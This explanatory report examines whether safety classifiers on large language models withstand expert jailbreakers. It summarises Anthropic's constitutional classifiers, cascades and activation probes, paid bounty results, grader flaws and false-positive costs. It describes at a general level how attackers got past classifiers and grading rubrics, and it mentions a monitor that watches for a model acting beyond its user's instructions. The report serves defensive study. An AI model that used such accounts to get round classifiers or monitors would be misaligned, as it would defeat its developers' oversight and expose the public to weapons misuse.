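# Can safety classifiers reliably stop dangerous AI outputs against expert attackers, and how soon must they?

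## What does it mean for a classifier to stop a category of output reliably?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. The companies that build the strongest ones want them to help with nearly everything, but to withhold a few kinds of help from ordinary users, mainly detailed guidance on biological and chemical weapons and on serious cyberattacks. A restricted category is a defined class of output, such as these, that the developer wants blocked. One of the main tools for blocking such output is a safety classifier, a model that judges whether an exchange between a user and the main model falls in a restricted category and can stop the answer if it does. Some classifiers are separate models, and others use the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

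Researchers disagree about whether safety classifiers can reliably stop dangerous outputs against expert attackers, and about how soon they must, given that the models they guard keep getting better at dangerous work. An expert attacker has skill in breaking safeguards, time, money and often automated tools, and adapts to the defence. The first question can't be answered without a definition of "reliably", and published tests measure at least four different things under that name.

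### Refusal training and classifiers

The older safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer adjusts the main model's parameters until it declines harmful requests. The same network then both contains the dangerous knowledge and controls whether it is output, so a prompt that changes the model's behaviour can also stop it from refusing.

When a model has a separate classifier, an attacker has to get a useful answer out of the model and also keep the classifier from flagging the exchange. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that coaxing the model past its refusals left the separate classifiers in place.

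Developers added classifiers because refusal training alone was failing. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that widely known techniques could get around the refusals of most AI models of the time. In a test described in Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts without classifiers and more than 95% with them.

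Developers keep refusal training when they add classifiers. They also review stored conversations later and pay people who report weaknesses. This approach, called defence in depth, combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must defeat all of them.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce output its developer meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most or all requests in a restricted category. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who tests safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information. He distinguishes this from a single occasion on which a model said something toxic.

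Studies define a universal jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's method, defines it as one that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain. The paper's contest asked for answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), used eight questions. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes methods that work across unrelated domains. A statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it specifies how many of the questions had to be answered and in how much detail.

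Universal jailbreaks matter most when causing harm requires answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues give three conditions for a model to raise a non-expert to roughly expert ability. The model must reliably provide accurate information, since a non-expert cannot check it. It must help with the vast majority of the separate problems that come up. Its answers must also be detailed and specific rather than textbook knowledge. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, unlike a single lucky answer, which meets none. In its safeguards report, Anthropic assumes that a would-be weapon maker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it does not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts about such weapons.

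Much depends on that assumption. Anthropic concedes that someone might instead get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, and that its protection is weaker in that case. The assumption also fits cyberattacks less well than biology, because a single output, such as a working description of an unknown flaw in software that millions of people run, could do great damage by itself. Under a draft severity scale from Anthropic, assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating for one sufficiently dangerous output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

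How a bypass is labelled already has consequences. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the finding as minor because weaker models, including competitors' products, could do the same things. CNAS called the severity contested while the model was still offline.

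### Attackers and access

Attackers vary widely in skill and resources. A curious user tries a prompt from a web forum and soon gives up. A skilled amateur will spend a few dozen hours on jailbreaking. An expert team does it professionally and builds software to search for weaknesses. A state can do all of this and can also use its intelligence services to target the model itself.

Skill at jailbreaking is separate from skill at making weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes weapons safeguards meant mainly to stop people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Few of them could break a good classifier unaided, but they could copy a working universal jailbreak that an expert had posted, and Anthropic treats this as the most likely route to harm. Anthropic forecast that such public jailbreaks would be available on no more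 than 10 to 20% of days.

Attackers reach a model in one of two ways. Most use the developer's service, where every request passes through computers that the developer controls and that run the classifiers. Others run the model on their own machines, using a copy of its weights (the model's parameters). Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, but the weights of other models have to be stolen. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a person with the weights can switch off any accompanying classifier and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer has no way to send a fix.

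Classifiers therefore help only against attackers who use the model through the service. Even there, coverage is incomplete, because Anthropic exempts some vetted customers whose work requires it, and an attacker could steal one of their access keys. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves out theft of weights because that is a matter for computer security. It also advises developers to state which attackers a claim about safeguards covers. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did so, and excluded state programmes that specifically target the company.

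### Four meanings of "reliable"

Anthropic writes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model. Reliability is therefore a matter of degree, and there are four things to measure.

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of attacks blocked. Anthropic tested the classifiers it was preparing to release in May 2025 by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting test cases. However, that test used a fixed set of known attacks, and an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 231 tries. Real attempts are not independent. Experts learn from each failure, which reduces the number of tries they need, but a developer can slow them down by investigating or banning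 accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier.

The time and money an attack requires are better measures of how well a classifier resists a determined attacker. The UK AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. Its experts broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a method that was already public, but had to develop a new method to break the later one, which took more than seven hours. Davies, whose team did the work, calls hours of effort a "pretty rough metric". The figure depends on who is searching and their tools, and it applies only to the first person to find the attack, because others can copy it if it becomes public. Effort is still the measure most directly connected to risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes using it in a model that estimates how far the added difficulty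 would deter real attackers.

Attacks also differ in breadth, the number of requests that one attack unlocks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the participants, 339 got past the first question and four got past all eight. Anthropic judged only one of those four successes to be a universal jailbreak and considered another borderline. The other two winners did not use one method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

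The last measure is how useful the jailbroken answers are. Jailbreaks that get past a classifier often make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% without a jailbreak to 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. In the public contest, jailbroken answers contained fewer of the expected details than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. That gap probably overstates the loss, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. However, the UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The loss of quality therefore seems to depend more on the attack than on the defence, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that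 lose less.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Anthropic published its figure of more than 95% blocked on the day it opened the public contest, and within a week a participant had a universal jailbreak for a system of the same design. That system did fairly well when measured by effort, since each of the four people who finished needed at least an estimated 33 hours. In a paid contest against one version of the newer system from Cunningham and colleagues, no participant found a single jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the contest then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Results also vary by category. Davies describes one model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other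 harmful requests.

### How false positives limit the defence

A developer could score perfectly on all four measures by blocking everything. A limit on the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that a classifier wrongly flags, prevents this. Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a tiny false positive rate produces far more false flags than true detections.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, it flags 95 harmful exchanges and misses five. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a human reviewer needed five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 100 people working full time.

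The usual laboratory test would hide this, because on a test set of half harmful and half harmless exchanges, 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harm, notes that when harm is rare, precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see.

Now suppose the developer makes the classifier flag more readily to catch four of the five missed exchanges, and the false positive rate rises to 1%. The classifier then wrongly flags about 100,000 exchanges a day to catch those four. Real systems face the same trade-off. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day on the invented service. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the rate of flagged traffic to 0.05%, or 5,000 exchanges a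 day on that service. If only 100 exchanges a day were harmful, nearly all of those flagged would still be harmless.

Developers deliberately set classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier launch. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Users whose requests trigger it get an answer from a weaker model instead of no answer, which makes false alarms less disruptive. In biology, however, Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

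## How do safety classifiers work, and what do they cost to run?

A safety classifier is typically a language model that a developer has retrained to output a score for harm instead of an answer. To build one, the developer has to define the restricted category, produce training examples and choose the score at which to block. Running it takes computation on every exchange. Anthropic has described its classifiers in two papers, one on the system it built in 2025 and one on a January 2026 redesign that needs much less computation.

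### From written rules to training data

Anthropic calls its method Constitutional Classifiers because it starts from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. In the example from Anthropic's post, the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution for their chemical-weapons classifier. It forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It also forbids help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks. The list of allowed content is much longer, and includes school laboratory work, the chemistry of cooking and fireworks, and very basic information about chemical weapons. It also includes serious crimes outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money and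 writing ransomware. A classifier trained on these rules should ignore requests for help with those crimes, leaving them to the main model's refusal training or to other classifiers.

Anthropic then generates training examples from the rules with a language model. This lets it respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without first collecting real conversations. The work has four steps:

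1. A model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same while the wording varies widely.
3. An automated attacker writes further jailbreak attempts.
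4. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless requests from outside contractors, to reduce false positives. It did not use customers' conversations for this pool.

Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed false positive rate, classifiers generally caught more harmful exchanges when they had more parameters, more training data or training data rewritten in more ways. However, training on attacks that would have failed anyway sometimes made the classifier worse.

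### Scoring an unfinished answer

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's prompt, and the output classifier scores the main model's answer without the prompt.

Scoring answers is harder because users expect to see text as the model produces it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the output classifier gives a new score after every token. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the text so far. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

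Each training answer has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. Training penalizes the classifier at every token for the gap between its score and that label. Using each token's own score keeps training stable. In real use, however, the highest score so far determines whether the system stops the answer, because it cannot take back a decision to stop. Training on the highest score reflects this but can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then produces a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the individual scores and shifted gradually to the highest score, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

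An output classifier can recognise a harmful answer but stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut the text off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or about 1.2% of all attempts, the user would already have seen harmful information. During Anthropic's first paid contest, a programming error in the surrounding software also let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error.

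Most of the protection in the contest system came from the input classifier. A model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of the participants' prompts. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the layers than for estimating how often an attack succeeds.

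### Thresholds and costs in 2025

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations for the input and output classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on harmless traffic. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and by at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse too much. False positives could not exceed 5% on WildChat conversations with a single question.

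The contest prototype's designers put robustness first and worked without such limits. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also took a lot of computation to run, because both classifiers were retrained copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. For the next version, Anthropic switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly extended the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. This version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

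The refusal figure is less precise than it looks because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes in its post that the rise was not statistically significant. The figure also applies only to a classifier for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with the contest's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The chemical-weapons classifier also raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

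The 23.7% figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices for each model and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. Prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens, because they can include long documents and earlier conversation, while answers averaged about 600. Prompts therefore made up 97% of the text the classifiers had to process, and most of the extra cost came from running them through a second model.

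Instead of training a classifier, a developer could instruct a general-purpose model to act as one. Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of this using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including one that reasoned in writing before deciding and one with 32 worked examples in its instructions. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused less real traffic and cost less to run than any of the three.

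### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Neither classifier in the 2025 design judged the prompt and the answer together, a weakness that better training could not fully remove. An instruction to heat a mixture gently for an hour and then let it cool could be part of a recipe for jam or for a poison, and only the prompt shows which. Attackers exploited this weakness when Anthropic tested the design further.

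Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's answer together with the prompt that led to it. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores each new batch of tokens with everything before it as the main model writes. Seeing the answer helps with prompts whose purpose is unclear, since the answer often makes it obvious. The change needed no new training method, because the team simply gave a standard input classifier the answer as well as the prompt. In paid attempts to break the system, serious jailbreaks per query fell by about half.

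The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the previous generation. The older system used a small model to check answers, while the new one used a retrained Claude 3.5 Haiku for both prompts and answers. Anthropic could limit the increase by storing intermediate results, so the classifier did not have to reprocess the whole prompt for each batch.

### A cascade of two classifiers

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a two-stage cascade. A classifier that needs less computation checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which determines whether to block the exchange.

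Suppose that checking one exchange with the second stage costs 1 unit. The first stage was about a third as large, so it costs about 0.33, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is then:

0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that cost (0.33 of 0.43), even though it is the cheaper model.

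The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the earlier exchange classifier. Part of this saving came from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the second stage three times cheaper. If these savings simply multiplied, the total cost would have fallen almost sevenfold, so the calculation above must leave out some of the real cost.

When the first stage of a cascade wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the system does some extra computation, usually without refusing, because the second stage must also flag the exchange. But if the first stage misses a harmful exchange, the second stage never checks it. If the first stage passed on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 95% of those, the system would catch 93%, which is less than the second stage would catch alone. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks Anthropic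 had recorded in its own tests. They set the second so that it would flag only 0.1% of WildChat conversations on its own.

By the same calculation, halving the share of traffic that reaches the second stage would reduce the total from 0.43 to 0.38. A first stage that added nothing to the total would reduce it to 0.10.

### Linear probes

A first stage that costs almost nothing is possible because the main model has already done most of the work. While it processes a text, it computes thousands of activations for every token, and these contain information about what the text means. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a probability of harm:

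pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds b to get a raw score called a logit. The sigmoid function σ converts the logit to a probability, so that −5 becomes 0.7%, 0 becomes 50% and 5 becomes 99.3%. Training the probe means finding values of W and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

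Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A basic probe has two problems in live use, and the team changed its training to deal with both. One is that a single token can produce a high score by accident, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. They therefore average the logits, written z, over a sliding window of the latest 16 tokens:

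mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen of these tokens have a logit of −5 and one has a logit of 10. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit is about −4.1, which gives a probability below 2%. Only a run of suspicious tokens can now trigger the probe. In live use, the team replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that the system has to store only one number between tokens.

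The other problem comes from giving each exchange a single label. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless question, after which only one becomes harmful. If training counted every token equally, the label for the shared opening would be "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. The probe would learn to give the opening a 50% probability of harm, although nothing harmful had happened yet. The team avoids this with a weighted loss, the loss being the total penalty that training tries to reduce:

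loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(mₜ))

wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(mₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The weights wₜ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1 and are largest where the averaged logit is highest. The setting τ controls how concentrated the weights are on the highest values, and the team set it to 1.

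For example, in a harmful exchange with only two scored positions, an opening with an averaged logit of −4 gets 0.03% of the weight, and a harmful passage with an averaged logit of 4 gets 99.97%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The same formula heavily penalizes false alarms, because a confident harmful score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets nearly all of the weight.

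Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to improve it). The probe worked best with both changes and worst with neither. It also did best when it used activations from every layer, or successive step of calculation, in the main model. In that form it missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly as few as the much larger second stage. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test used recorded attacks, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

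The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. On the recorded attacks, the combination also beat a pair of separate classifiers that cost more to run. The team chose the best mix using the same test data, which would slightly inflate the result, but giving both equal weight worked almost as well.

### The production system

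Anthropic's final design is a cascade with the probe as its first stage. The probe scores every exchange as the main model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Anthropic tried this design on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real exchanges without blocking any. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with their earlier designs as follows:

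| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the probe costs nothing to run and 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which accounts well for the eightfold reduction the team reports.

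The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in computation, compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any design in the table. Compared with the previous generation, the cut is about 29-fold. If that generation still added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, the production system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the models they guard between the two papers.

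The improvement in refusals was smaller. The paper presents its 0.05% refusal rate alongside the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, but the older figure came from a small sample and a different classifier. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. The cascade without probes refused slightly less than the production system, but Anthropic accepted the extra refusals in return for a large saving and, in its own tests, fewer serious jailbreaks. These rates are all averages over general traffic, so they don't show how often the classifiers interrupt a working biologist.

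A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because its weights fit that model's activations. A developer therefore has to train and calibrate a new probe for each release, whereas a separate classifier that processes only text can guard any model.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system, which scans all conversations with the company's most capable released model in two stages. First, fast topical classifiers check whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI uses classifiers that rely on activations alongside an updated version of an older kind. If any of them flags the content, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, works out where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

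OpenAI's design differs from Anthropic's mainly in the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage screens for a subject, while Anthropic's screens for attempts to obtain restricted output. It is easier to recognise that a conversation is about biology than that it is dangerous, and the subject may be harder for an attacker to hide. But ordinary biology and security work also goes to the more expensive second stage.

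OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 as a further safeguard for higher-risk uses. They monitor the main model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The answer then either resumes or stops for good. A false alarm from the activation classifier only delays the answer, unless the separate check makes the same mistake. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

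According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitors take in more context for users the company considers high risk, and the main model refuses a wider range of their cybersecurity requests. These measures are meant to catch attacks spread over several harmless-looking conversations. OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

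OpenAI's description of these misuse monitors doesn't give the share of traffic that reaches the safety reasoner or how much computation the monitors add, so outsiders can't repeat the cascade arithmetic for OpenAI's system. OpenAI presents the description as a summary of an internal report and says it held back some details, partly because they could help attackers. It does say that another monitor, which looks for the model acting outside its user's instructions, takes significant computation. That monitor runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation, but some harmful actions may happen before it does so.

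Google has described its safeguards in more general terms. Its update on its responsibility work (Google, 2026) says that it supplements the model's training with "out-of-model mitigations, such as safety filters", but the update does not specify whether the filters use activations, how Google sets their thresholds or what they cost. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, lists weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research among the areas where severe risks are most likely. Google DeepMind updated the framework behind that report in April 2026 and refers readers to its safety reports for its plans to reduce these risks.

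## What happened when developers paid experts to break their own classifiers?

Developers test their classifiers partly by offering outsiders money to find and report weaknesses, mostly through programmes called bug bounties. Anthropic has published the fullest results. Outsiders broke its later classifiers less often than its earlier ones, but the counts are so small that luck could explain much of the difference.

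### The prototype and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues recruited people to attack Anthropic's prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including university researchers, experienced testers of language models and motivated newcomers. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, they tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also showed them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

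Anthropic's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is the cautious end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The team based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it against the hours participants reported, which people may exaggerate. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour at the mean estimate. That is a low average rate for skilled security work, although someone who expected to win the top prize would have expected a higher rate.

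Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included an answer to the easiest, so the result of such a contest depends heavily on which questions the developer picks.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's record to roughly estimate real-world protection. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project. If the steps were independent and each required a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The team calls its model illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent. The estimate also assumes that nobody has a universal jailbreak. An attacker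 with one would get an answer at nearly every step, so having more steps would add little protection.

The prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests for Anthropic to sell it. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, and counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort on eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

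Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four finished on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic accepted only one method as universal, from a team of two. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer, which a novice could not have done. Anthropic paid both prizes and added money for the other two finishers, for a total of $55,000.

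Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who kept triggering them. Both points are fair for a novice working alone. But an attacker who knows enough chemistry to judge an answer needs instant feedback less, and an expert can develop a jailbreak on harmless test questions of the same kind before using it.

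### How a rubric decides what counts

These results all depend on a rule for how harmful an answer must be to count. Anthropic's bounties use a rubric, a checklist of information that a useful answer would contain. A model without refusal training answers each question, and a language model lists the key information those answers tend to share. A grading model then gives the jailbroken answer a point for each item it contains, and the answer passes if it earns at least half the average score of the model without refusal training. In a worked example, an answer in French still earned 6 of 12 points because the grader matches content rather than wording.

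The result depends heavily on the threshold for success. In the prototype test, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half the unguarded model's detail. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five. They set a lower threshold in their automated tests of the later chemical-weapons classifier, where an answer needed to cover only a quarter of the expected topics, including at least two distinct harmful ones. The claims that classifiers blocked more than 95% of attacks and that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore rest on different definitions of success.

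Many of the highest-scoring reports in the prototype test exploited the grader more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was close to harmless and still got points for the answer. Others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, so the results probably overstate what attackers obtained. But participants spent some of their time beating the grader instead of the classifiers, so the test was less thorough than the total hours imply.

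Graders also make the opposite mistake. In the public demonstration, the grading model refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most people who had this problem ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the two participants who had reached the last question without passing it.

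Researchers outside Anthropic use many different graders, which makes the success rates they report hard to compare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six of these graders on the same answers and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Five of the six rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from the grading method. One of the two test sets had 330 answers, none of them outright refusals. The annotators had judged 73 of these answers to be successful jailbreaks.

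The best grader, JADES, breaks each harmful question into smaller questions and scores them separately. It agreed with the annotators on 95.2% of the answers. The grader from JailbreakBench, a public test set, asks a model for one overall verdict and agreed on 85.5%. Mu's percentages imply that this second grader marked about 85 answers as successful, including about 30 that the annotators had rejected, and missed about 18 real successes. It would have reported a success rate of about 26%, compared with 22% by human judgment and 23% by JADES.

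That gap is modest only because missed successes cancelled out many of the false alarms. When an attack rarely works, there are few successes to miss, so little offsets the false alarms. At the same error rates, an attack that produced only useless answers would score about 12% with the JailbreakBench grader and about 4% with JADES. Measuring a strong defence therefore requires a more accurate grader than measuring a weak one.

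Mu used only English answers, and each test set came from a team that had also built one of the graders, although JADES ranked first on both. The study did not include Anthropic's grader. Anthropic's bounties have some protection against random grading errors, because a serious finding requires many passing answers in one report. A grader that made random errors on 4% of answers would almost never make six in a set of eight. That protection fails when a participant finds a systematic weakness in the grader and uses it on every question, as some did in the prototype test.

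### The 2026 results

Cunningham and colleagues used the same approach to compare three newer designs with the older one, which had separate input and output classifiers. Participants had to find one method for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. The team counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions that scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. This was a lower bar than for a universal jailbreak.

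Participants tested some systems far more than others, so the team's main measure is high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The team counted queries only from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using their access for something else. The last column below adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, which are calculated from the team's counts and do not appear in the paper.

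| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

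Four of the attacks on the old design were universal, which here means they answered all eight questions with half the unguarded model's detail. Participants reported that finding one took an average of 27 hours. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. For the cascade, the team claims only that no single jailbreak answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, so one may have answered all eight with half the detail.

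### What such small counts can show

A Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count, assuming findings are rare and independent. The intervals for the old design and the exchange classifier overlap almost completely. Two systems can still differ when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison helps. If the exchange classifier were as weak as the old design appeared to be, 226,000 queries would turn up about 4.2 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and participants would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five.

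The production system's single finding is no more decisive. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. The old design had four in 695,000 queries, so an equally weak system would average 1.1 in 198,000, and participants would find none about a third of the time.

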